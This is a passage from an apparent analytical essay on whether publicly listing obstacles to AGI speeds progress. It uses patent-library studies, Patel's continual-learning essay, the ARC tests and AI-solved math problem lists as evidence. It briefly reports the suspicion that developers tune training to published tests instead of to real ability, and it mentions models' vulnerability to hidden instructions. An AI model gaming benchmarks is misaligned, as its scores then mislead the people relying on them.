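New information was probably more valuable to the inventors in these studies than it would be to the staff of a leading AI company. Many users of the patent libraries were individuals or entrepreneurs who previously had to travel far to see the full collection. In a 2018 draft, Furman and colleagues reported that the boost from a library disappeared after the Internet arrived. Even complete technical solutions gave the library's neighbourhood no advantage once people could find them elsewhere. AI researchers can already read almost any public criticism of their models and can test the models themselves.

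The 1999 law had its largest effects where information had been hardest for Americans to get. Hegde and colleagues found that the time to a first citation fell by 37% when they used Japanese twins for comparison, and by 20% when they used European twins in the same analysis. Few American inventors could read the Japanese version, so they learned more from the American publication. The law made very little difference to citations of patents filed through an international system that Americans could already search easily. It also did not consistently change how often firms cited their own earlier patents, which they already knew about.

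The wartime secrecy orders fit this pattern. Gross found that the orders had no detectable effect on later citations for contractors in the government's research programme. Those contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so people who needed to know about it were more likely to hear of it. A large AI laboratory resembles that programme in that hundreds of its researchers can tell each other about failures that outsiders never see.

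Iaria and colleagues found that when the First World War cut off international scientific contact, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the less productive half, apparently because they had made better use of frontier research. Able, well-funded laboratories can therefore still benefit from outside ideas, and they may be best placed to exploit a published diagnosis that is both correct and new. The same study suggests that such diagnoses are rare, because the top 1% of papers mattered much more than the top 3%. Most public lists of obstacles contain nothing at that level.

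AGI research has four or five leading laboratories, so the effect of an essay may depend on whether one research director reads and believes it. An 18% rise in patenting around a library, by contrast, is an average over thousands of people, whose individual mistakes and lucky finds largely cancel out. The average effect of essays could be close to zero while the effect of a particular essay is large. Studies of thousands of patents can estimate the average fairly well, but they provide little evidence about such rare cases.

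### A generous estimate for AI

The patent library figure can serve as a rough upper bound. Suppose public discussion of obstacles speeds up AI research by 18%, as much as a new library raised patenting nearby. If developers would otherwise need 24 months to reach AGI, they would need about 20.3 months (24 / 1.18), so discussion would bring AGI forward by about 3.7 months. If they would otherwise need 12 months, it would bring AGI forward by about 1.8 months.

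This is an upper bound for a typical list of obstacles, for several reasons. The patent library gave its readers complete solutions rather than a list of problems. Those readers had no easy substitute for the library, and the advantage disappeared when they got one. The 18% also includes every extra patent, however minor, whereas an advance in AI makes AGI arrive sooner only if it removes an obstacle that was delaying everyone. The calculation also assumes that all research speeds up by 18%, including the parts that depend on computing power. In the formula Tadepalli used, where research labour counts for slightly more than half, an 18% gain in labour productivity alone would save about two months out of 24.

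The 18% is an average over everyone within 15 miles of the library, including inventors who never visited it, so those who used it must have gained more. An AI laboratory that takes a list of obstacles seriously is more like a regular visitor than an average resident, which suggests an effect above 18%. But a regular visitor in 1980 found thousands of inventions that were new to them, and a laboratory probably learns less from reading in an essay that its models forget things.

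The break in scientific contact after 1914 would give a much higher upper limit for the effect. If silence reduced AI research by a third, as the loss of German science did for American biochemists, 24 months of work would take about 36. That figure better fits a case where laboratories lose access to nearly all outside research. The libraries are more like public discussion of obstacles because they added one source of information to the many that inventors already had.

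An exceptional disclosure can save more than the bound of 3.7 months in 24. The Kaplan scaling rule misdirected developers' computing budgets until 2022, and a convincing early correction might have been more useful than many patents. People who believe they have found a similar obstacle cannot rely on averages from farm machinery and chemistry to estimate the effect of disclosing it. For the obstacles usually found on public lists, the economic evidence makes a saving of more than a few months unlikely and is compatible with no saving.

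## What happened after obstacles to AGI were named in public

Economists have not studied what happens after somebody publishes a list of open problems. But in a few cases in AI's history, people prominently named particular obstacles to AGI on known dates, and there is some record of what researchers did next. If researchers overcame an obstacle a year after a famous essay, the essay may not have helped, because they may already have been working on the problem or would soon have started anyway.

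### Continual learning before the essay

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay explaining why he didn't think AGI was close. He wrote that language models do not get better at a job by doing it, and he called this lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". Patel had given models short, self-contained language tasks and rated their work 5 out of 10. A human assistant who started at that level would improve with feedback, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He was willing to bet at even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the essay at length in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

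Models have this weakness because companies freeze their weights at release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up stored notes about earlier conversations, and its weights have not changed.

Companies could keep training a model after release, but catastrophic forgetting would damage its older skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from malicious users, and it would cost more to run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that companies save money by processing many users' requests together through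 one shared set of weights, which would be harder if each user's copy had learned different things.

Researchers had long known all this. *Why We Need Continual Learning* traces the problem to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), had been working on it for years. In September 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a company trying to build AGI that had raised $20 million the year before (Amii, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*, 2023). *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published two months before Patel's essay, described how companies might get round the obstacle, first by giving a model extra training on recent data every week, then every day, and eventually by finding a more elegant method.

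Google researchers had also published a possible part of the solution, a design called Titans, on the last day of 2024, six months before the essay. Titans adds a small memory network to the main model. During use, the main model's weights stay frozen, so it keeps its general skills. When the memory network's predictions are badly off, it adjusts its own weights to store the new association. Old associations gradually fade. The largest version had 760 million weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

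So developers already knew the problem existed before Patel's essay. If the essay had an effect, it was as an attention hazard that made people treat this obstacle as more important than the others they knew about.

### After the essay

The replies contained more technical detail than the essay. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose formula appeared earlier, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Greenblatt thought reinforcement learning could do the same for a model, but that current models were worse than people at two parts of it. They could not judge their own work reliably, and they learned too little from each example. An essay by a podcaster who disclaimed technical expertise had thus prompted a researcher to publicly explain a problem and suggest roughly how to fix it. Naming an obstacle can therefore lead to disclosures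 riskier than the essay that named it, though Greenblatt's two points were hardly secret either.

Another obstacle in the essay was the difficulty of training models to operate a computer. Mowshowitz thought it looked solvable but wouldn't "keep working for the big labs for free" by explaining in more detail how he would do it. He had already suggested a few simple remedies for forgetful coding assistants, such as having them leave comments in the code explaining why an improvement was there.

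In August 2025, two months after the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. Anthropic might have run a quick experiment in that time, but his claim more likely drew on work already under way when the essay appeared. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

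Google published Nested Learning in November 2025. The paper shares its authors with Titans and extends the same line of work, so the essay probably did not prompt it. An ordinary model's weights never change during use, and its working memory disappears afterwards. Nested Learning adds groups of weights that change at different speeds between those extremes. The fast groups pick up new material, while the slower ones protect what the model already knows.

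In one test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, from material supplied during use. An ordinary model forgot the first language when it learned the second. A model with three levels of changing weights did nearly as well on each as if it had learned only that one. But the largest model built entirely on the new design had only 1.3 billion weights, and the paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was already around and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

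New companies have also formed. Sutton left Keen and started Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). They want an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses (The Next Web, *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*). In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Engram, whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to embed new information in a model's weights as deeply as the original training does. NeoCognition, a spin-out from Ohio State University, raised $40 million in April 2026 for agents that learn a specialty on the job (Creative Collaboration, *NeoCognition's $40M bet on self-learning AI agents*, 2026).

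These companies fit the idea that publicity attracts money and people. Yet Sutton would surely have pursued continual learning without Patel. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a talk he gave in August 2025 about agents that learn continually, and he had worked on the subject long before that. NeoCognition's $40 million is twice what Keen raised in 2022, but two funding rounds are too few to show a trend, and by 2026 investors were putting far more money into every kind of AI company. A better test would compare continual learning's share of AI funding, or of papers, before and after June 2025. If its share of funding stayed the same while total AI funding tripled, funding for continual learning would also have tripled, with none of the increase due to the essay.

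Patel himself did not think the leading laboratories had changed course. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a follow-up essay from 2026, he described their main bet as training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, which optimists hoped would make up for weaknesses such as the lack of continual learning. He wrote that the laboratories were "throwing away the most valuable data", meaning what their models could learn from real work. He may have underestimated what they were doing in private, but a year of prominent advocacy had not visibly changed their public strategy.

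The best testimony that Patel had some influence comes from Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, an AI company that had raised $3 billion by November 2025. That month, he said on Patel's podcast that he believed Patel had "advocated for continual learning more than other people", and he called the idea important and correct. But he didn't say that Patel had changed what the company worked on, and he may have held the view for years.

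### How far models learn on the job in late 2026

Whether developers have overcome the obstacle depends partly on what counts as learning. In a 2026 position paper, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count stored memories and learning from the current conversation, which are already in wide use, and changes to weights after release, which they describe as still under research. Lawfare wrote early that year that no method of changing weights was robust enough for the leading models.

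Models have steadily become better at remembering things without changes to their weights. They can search their notes, read very long documents and summarise their own work before they run out of space. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better versions of these methods will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without a breakthrough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people, and thought that building bigger and better systems would produce something indistinguishable from it. If he was right, any researchers Patel persuaded may have lost time on a problem that those systems would have solved anyway.

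Developers have also shortened the time between updates. In September 2026 Patel recorded *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* with three researchers, and 张's Chinese-language report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, summarises the discussion. One of the researchers, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, said that the coding-tool company Cursor tests a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it beats the old one. That schedule is very close to the weekly and daily training in *AI 2027*.

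Small updates for a single customer or task still cause trouble. O'Neill said that after hundreds of them, a model trained to imitate examples begins to lose its general skills. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves those skills better but adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, the critic of secrecy among alignment researchers, said on the same panel that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why companies keep building new ones. The panel expected the time between releases to shrink from months to hours, and thought continual learning would count as solved only when that happened.

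In November a team led by Jiajun Fan reported a different approach, in which a model edits its own weights. The team gave a model access to its 27 billion weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the model found an internal pattern that separated the answers it had finished from those where it ran out of space, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite the work as a turning point. So far, though, the model has only repaired a fault in how it answers questions. It has not done what Patel asked for, which was to spend months in a job, learn what a new employee would learn and keep its other skills.

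In late November 2026, Patel still said that models lacked basic learning abilities and that this made them less productive (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He said a system that could solve the hardest problems in mathematics still couldn't be his video editor. The satisfying solution Douglas had predicted for 2026 had not appeared in public by then.

Patel shortened his forecast anyway. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he predicted it would arrive in 2030 or sooner. He now thinks that AI will soon match the best human AI researchers, because so much of their work produces results that can be checked, and that automated researchers will then remove whatever obstacles remain. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had said much the same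 in reply to the original essay, and gave even odds that continual learning would be solved by the end of 2028.

If they are right, continual learning was never the obstacle that determined when AGI would arrive. Automated AI research would come first and continual learning would follow quickly, so starting on it earlier would save little time. If they are wrong and automated research stalls without continual learning, extra effort since 2025 could matter more. In either case, the obstacle was public, people were already working on it and companies had a strong commercial reason to overcome it, so the essay has probably had very little effect on when AGI arrives.

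### The ARC tests

In 2019, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to expose a weakness in AI systems. He thought that most AI tests rewarded skill that developers could gain by adding training data. ARC consists of small puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable. Each one follows a new rule, so memorising old answers helps very little.

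In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prize money. They believed progress towards AGI had stalled because companies were all pursuing the same approach and no longer publishing their methods. They wanted to speed up open progress, so teams had to publish their solutions to win. This is the opposite of Conjecture's request. The organisers named a weakness because they hoped others would overcome it sooner.

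The scores below come from different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

| Test | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 2020 | About 20% for the winner of an early contest |
| First version | Early 2024 | 33% |
| First version | Late 2024 | 53.5% for the winner of the ARC Prize |
| First version | December 2024 | 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, or 87.5% with far more computing power |
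| Second version | March 2025 | Single figures for the best reasoning models |
| Second version | Late 2025 | 24% for the contest winner, about 54% for the best commercial model |
| Second version | February 2026 | About 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| Third version | March 2026 | Below 1% for leading models |

For more than four years after Chollet named the weakness, progress was slow. Scores rose by about 13 percentage points between the 2020 contest and early 2024, and then by 20 in roughly six months of the ARC Prize. The prize probably helped, but language models had also become much better by 2024. The contest also combined attention with money, a deadline and a leaderboard, so the effect of attention alone is hard to isolate, as it is with the Royal Agricultural Society's prizes. At most, the early years suggest that naming an obstacle without much money or publicity can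 fail to get researchers to work on it.

Commercial laboratories soon overtook the open contest. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so it was paying attention to the test, but its jump in score came mainly from reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, three months after the contest began, and must have started developing it well before. So the ARC Prize cannot have prompted the method that contributed most to beating the first version of the test. It may have encouraged laboratories to apply that method to the puzzles, but this wouldn't necessarily bring AGI closer.

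Most of the leading entrants shared their findings to compete for the prize money, but the highest-scoring team, at 55.5%, chose not to publish its solution. It therefore could not win, and the prize went to the team with 53.5%.

A test also helps developers more than just naming an obstacle does, because they can measure every attempt against it and drop whatever fails. This may explain how scores on the second version rose from single figures to 85% in eleven months. But a test can also lead developers to work on passing it instead of overcoming the obstacle. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever suspected that companies choose training tasks with the published tests in mind, and that this partly explains why models score well on them but fail at ordinary work. Similarly, a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming competitions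 may become a worse programmer than one who practised for 100 hours and had more general ability.

The third version replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading models of March 2026 scored close to zero. That November, Patel still cited how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between people and AI. Chollet's underlying complaint, that AI systems are poor at learning new things from little experience, therefore still applies after two tests designed to expose that weakness. Developers clearly responded to the tests, but it is much less clear that the tests helped them address the weakness.

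### What laboratories disclose themselves

Laboratories also name obstacles. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The paper is mainly about what might happen between AGI and superintelligence, but it also describes what AGI still requires. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach will not be enough, and write that researchers are "frantically working to identify and add the missing ingredients". Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, much longer working memory and reliable decisions in changing environments.

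They then give seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, with something that might counter each one:

| Possible bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data runs out | Simulations, AI-generated data, agents that learn by acting |
| Costs and demand for resources grow too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Large pretrained networks are not enough | New components or a new approach |
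| Research gets harder as easy ideas run out | AI that makes research more productive |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form its own | Learning through interaction, large groups of AI systems |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI help with grading, though much remains unsolved |
| Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to a deliberate slowdown | Economic pressure and rivalry between countries |

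This is close to the kind of list that Conjecture had asked people not to write, and it came from one of the companies most able to use it. But a competitor would learn little from it. Most of the items have been debated publicly for years, and Genewein and colleagues present the size of each bottleneck as an open research question. The countermeasures are general directions that many groups are already following. For example, an engineer who read "use simulations" would not learn which simulations to build or how to train a model on them.

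Google DeepMind had a commercial reason to keep anything valuable to itself, so its decision to publish the list suggests that it didn't consider the list valuable to rivals. But it might have published because it wanted outside researchers to work on its problems for free, or because it thought the public should prepare. Either motive would be a reason to think that naming obstacles has some effect, though in the second case the effect would be on the public rather than on researchers.

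In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said openly that models generalise far worse than people do, and called this fundamental. He also partly explained why. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, he said, because people have a robust inner sense of whether they are doing well, similar to what machine-learning researchers call a value function. This sense tells them they are going wrong long before they finish a task, whereas models usually get a score only at the end.

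Patel then asked how developers would need to change training to give models the same ability. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions about it, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He thought it could be done, because people have the ability, and that some principle of machine learning explained it.

Sutskever named the obstacle and partly explained it, withholding only the fix. Listeners still learned from his refusal that a leading researcher believed a solution existed and thought he had some idea of it, which might encourage a rival to look. They could not tell whether the idea worked. His company sells no product and depends on having better ideas than its rivals, so commercial interest explains his refusal at least as well as concern about safety does.

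Anthropic similarly removed findings from METR's assessment that might have helped competitors. People at these companies talk about what AI cannot do but keep what they know about improving it private. They know more than outsiders about which disclosures help a rival, so their behaviour is evidence that most of the value to a rival lies in the fixes. It is weaker evidence about harm to the public, because a company loses nothing when a disclosure speeds up its own progress towards AGI and its competitors' equally.

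Sutskever thought that words can steer a whole field. He said people learned what to do from the single word "scaling", and companies liked it because buying more computing power was a safer investment than research. By his account, the word was so influential that everyone began doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. The term "continual learning" could perhaps have as much influence, but naming an obstacle doesn't show companies how to overcome it. Scaling came with a recipe and good evidence that the recipe worked, so companies knew how to spend their money.

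### How quickly others find the same idea

Chain-of-thought prompting is a more direct test of whether silence would delay a discovery. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reports that several people found it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano does not want AI to advance faster and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, called for a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier until safety work is ready for it.

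When several people find the same trick, one person's silence can delay it only until the next person finds it. Suppose three people found the trick in those two months, at random times, which is one discovery every 20 days on average. If one of them had kept quiet, the next discovery would have come about three weeks later. To delay it for a year, almost everyone who experimented with the model would have had to keep quiet. The people who found it also didn't need a list of obstacles. They were playing with a new model, GPT-3, and could see that it was bad at arithmetic.

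The trick still spread slowly. Google researchers named it in a January 2022 paper, about a year and a half after the first discoveries, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than two and a half years after that. Discovery took weeks, but the field took much longer to take the idea seriously and build it into training. If a respected researcher had publicised the trick in the summer of 2020, this might have happened many months sooner. Christiano's evidence therefore counts against the view that ideas stay hidden when their discoverers are silent, but it is less informative about whether publicity speeds up their use.

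Patel noted that two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the basic idea of training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds simple. In his reply to Patel's essay, Mowshowitz thought most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that a developer who already knew it worked would need roughly four months. By those figures, a developer who knows which method works saves about 20 months compared with one who knows only that models reason badly.

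Other ideas took longer to discover. Douglas believes that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years before it was published in 2017. Patel explains that many of them had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism at its centre. This is easier to say in hindsight. But if Douglas is right, a large and able field missed an important combination of known parts, and someone pointing it out in 2015 could have saved a lot of time.

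People probably found chain of thought sooner because it was so easy to try, whereas the transformer required them to give up a standard component, build something else and train it. Examples of quick rediscovery also tend to make silence look less effective than it is, because Christiano could count the people who found chain of thought, but nobody can count the useful ideas that no one has had yet.

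### What comparison could show an effect

None of these cases shows how long developers would have taken if nobody had named the obstacle. Continual learning might have advanced just as fast without Patel. Without a prize, ARC scores might have risen at the same time or a few months later. As with prizes, people also tend to name obstacles that already look ready to be solved. Patel also named the obstacle repeatedly, first in an essay and then in interviews, the follow-up essay and an August 2026 episode that StationLM lists as "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning", so no single date separates before from after.

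Continual learning should be compared with obstacles that seemed equally important in early 2025 but had no famous advocate. Genewein and colleagues mention some, including models' poor handling of uncertainty and their vulnerability to instructions hidden in the text they read. Suppose that papers on continual learning rose from 100 to 180 in a year, while papers on the comparison obstacles rose from 100 to 170. Publicity could then account for about 10 of the 80 extra papers. The comparison would be convincing only if the number of papers on each subject had been growing at a similar rate before the essay.

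Papers leave out most of what happens inside companies. Laboratories could disclose when they formed each team, how much computing power they gave it, and the documents that first proposed the work. If a proposal from July 2025 cites Patel, and the company had nobody working on the problem in May, that would be good evidence of influence. Outsiders can sometimes get this kind of access, as METR did when it spent three months inside Anthropic for its assessment.

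The effect on the date of a solution would be far harder to measure. Patel and Kokotajlo, both well informed, differed by about four years on when continual learning would be solved. If the time needed to overcome an obstacle had a standard deviation of 24 months, and naming the obstacle saved three months, a study would need about 1,000 named and 1,000 unnamed obstacles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Nobody has a list of obstacles to AGI anywhere near that long, so researchers can realistically hope to measure only whether publicity shifts research effort, and then estimate from that how much time it saves.

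## Public lists of open problems given to AI systems

An AI system can try every problem on a long list of open problems, while people have to choose which ones to work on. In 2026, OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 problems, which would take a mathematician about 333 years at a month each.

Several arguments about naming obstacles assume a human reader. Bostrom's attention hazard depends on attention being scarce. If an AI system tries every problem on a list, the order of the list doesn't matter, though a problem missing from it may never get tried. Leo Gao argued that people ignore strangers' ideas about AI because there are too many to follow up. A laboratory has less reason to ignore these ideas if testing one costs a few hundred dollars and takes almost no staff time. It also matters less whether engineers read LessWrong, because companies train their models on much of the public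 web and the models can search the rest.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October.

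*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000, and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which is normal in research mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

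OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $500, including the failures, the total was $2 million, or about $5,400 per result. Some results cost much more than the average. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI used something beyond its standard procedure for that proof, probably with far more computing.

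The number of failed attempts matters as much as the cost of a success. In August, OpenAI reported new results on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, took this to be the cost of each problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

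Famous problems were solved as well as obscure ones. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic then proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, using the company's internal models.

For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a half-life of about 100 years for notable conjectures, based on a sample mentioned on Wikipedia. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about a third of a problem per hundred in six months. The estimate has known biases, but correcting them would hardly bring the number settled near 32.

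Most of these problems had been public for decades, so publicity can't explain why the solutions came in 2026, after the models had improved. It may still explain which problems the models solved.

### Where the problems came from

OpenAI did not say in its announcement where it got the 4,000 problems, but it had used a curated collection earlier in the year. In May, its model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This was one of the problems the model solved when OpenAI tested it on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Nobody had aimed the model at that conjecture in particular. Mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős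 Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Erdős posed thousands of questions, and erdosproblems.com collects many of them. The site listed 1,179 when Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described it. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* puts the number in the site's database at 1,221 by 17 October 2026. Even if OpenAI had used all of them, more than two thirds of the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's set must have come from somewhere else.

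Others have also given Erdős problems to AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 it attempted, according to the reference page *Erdős problems*. Backlist's *AI-driven formal proof search for open Erdős problems* puts DeepMind's cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an American amateur, solved one by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

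Users of a curated site don't have to hunt through old papers, and each question is stated precisely enough to paste into a prompt. The labels marking problems as open are less dependable. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, but it had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems site, had marked those problems as open because he didn't know of the papers. The list was still useful because it gave people a reason to search for each answer.

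### Whether listing made the difference

The chance that an AI solves a problem is the chance that somebody gives it the problem, multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. A list mainly affects the first. Suppose a model solves 9% of the problems it is given, and people give it 80% of the listed problems but only 10% of equally hard unlisted ones. It then solves 7.2% of the listed problems and 0.9% of the unlisted ones, an eightfold difference that comes entirely from how many of each people gave it.

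The same pattern could arise without a list, because people may try famous problems on AI systems anyway. A 2005 textbook called the unit distance problem possibly the best known in its field, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out, so somebody would surely have tried it on a strong model before long. But fame cannot explain most of the October results. Leech and colleagues found that only 90 of the 372 problems are among the 500 that AI systems rank as most important. The other three quarters are less prominent, so people were less likely to think of them without a collection to draw on.

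A trial called First Proof removed public listing altogether. Eleven mathematicians wrote down ten problems from their own research that had never appeared online, and gave AI systems a week. An internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Its success rate was far higher than in the trials on open problems:

| Trial | Problems | Result |
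|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solved (2.5%) |
| OpenAI, First Proof | 10 unpublished problems | At least 5 solved (50%) |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | Solutions or progress on 372 (9%) |

The trials used different models, and the First Proof problems were known to be solvable with existing mathematics because the mathematicians who posed them had already solved them. Many of the 4,000 may be beyond any current method. At least a couple of the First Proof problems had been open for years before they were solved, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). First Proof suggests that a model can solve a problem nobody has discussed in public, but mathematicians still had to notice the problem, state it exactly and give it to the model.

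The Erdős database is weaker evidence than it first seems. Willems reports that its resolved share rose from 35.5% in the first snapshot to 47.2%, with 224 more problems resolved. But the database also grew, and some of the new entries may have been solved long before anyone added them. The percentages imply that it began with about 990 problems, about 640 of them open, and 645 were open in October. Willems also warns that the dates don't show which model helped with a solution, if any did.

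A fairer test would start with unlisted conjectures from research papers. Researchers could match each with a listed problem of similar age, field and number of citations, then give both to the same model with the same budget. If the model solved the same share of each group, listing would matter only because it gets a problem tried. The full set of 4,000 problems, with the source of each and the 3,600 or so failures included, would allow a rougher comparison.

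### Why obstacles to AGI are harder to hand over

Even in mathematics, most open problems are not ready for an agent. Left to Solve, a public website, lists 57,410 of them and invites people to have their AI agents work on one. In late November 2026, only 1,939 of these, about 3%, had a precise statement in Lean. The agents had produced 368 proofs, mostly of known results, and had solved no open problem. All 368 had arrived within the previous day, so the site was too new to call this a failure.

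Obstacles to AGI are much vaguer. A request to make a model learn on the job doesn't specify which job, how much the model should learn or what it may forget. After OpenAI's success at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, a member of its team told Scientific American that the tasks involved in AGI would be "more loosely specified and harder overall", and not easy to judge as correct or incorrect.

Checking matters because an AI that tries every problem fails at most of them. Suppose agents make 4,000 attempts to overcome obstacles and four of them work. If the test wrongly passes one failure in twenty, about 200 failures will pass along with the four successes, and researchers will need further experiments to tell them apart. The proof checker Lean passes almost no wrong proofs, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

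Attempts to overcome obstacles to AGI also cost more than attempts at mathematics problems. If one experiment takes $1 million of computing power, the $2 million that might have paid for 4,000 attempts at mathematics pays for two. Somebody must choose which two to run, so an essay that influences the choice can matter again. An AI can help to choose, and it can start with cheap experiments on small models, but ideas that work only at large scale would look useless in those experiments.

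Some AI research problems do resemble mathematics problems. An agent asked to train a small model to a given test score with less computing has a numerical target and can try hundreds of variations. In a similar experiment by Jiajun Fan's team, a model edited its own weights, but the researchers had to supply the grades that showed whether a change helped.

An obstacle that comes with an automatic test is more useful to an AI reader than the same obstacle described in an essay. Epoch AI built a list of this kind for mathematics. The pilot release of its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems had 14 unsolved problems, each with a prompt and a program to check answers. Epoch AI acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that the need for checkable answers biases the collection towards problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm. A similar collection for AGI would probably include the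 measurable parts of an obstacle such as continual learning and leave out the parts that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### When an AI can write the list

A public list of open problems is more valuable when AI systems can attempt each problem with few resources, because each one is then more likely to get serious work. This assumes the developer doesn't have its own list. AI systems are increasingly able to draw one up, and when they do, a public list adds little.

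In mathematics, AI systems already do part of the work of compiling these lists. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), the ranking that Leech and colleagues used, language models from several companies compared problems in pairs, and a statistical model combined the results to rank 1,273 candidates. Language models can also extract new conjectures from recent papers and estimate how hard each would be. People posed most of the problems, but they no longer have to collect and sort them.

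A leading AI laboratory has better material than public lists for identifying obstacles to AGI. It can have agents read records of millions of failed tasks, group the failures by likely cause and propose experiments. An outsider's observation that models forget things helps the laboratory only if this analysis hasn't already found the problem. If the laboratory repeats the analysis every month and would have found the obstacle in the next round, a public list saves at most two weeks on average.

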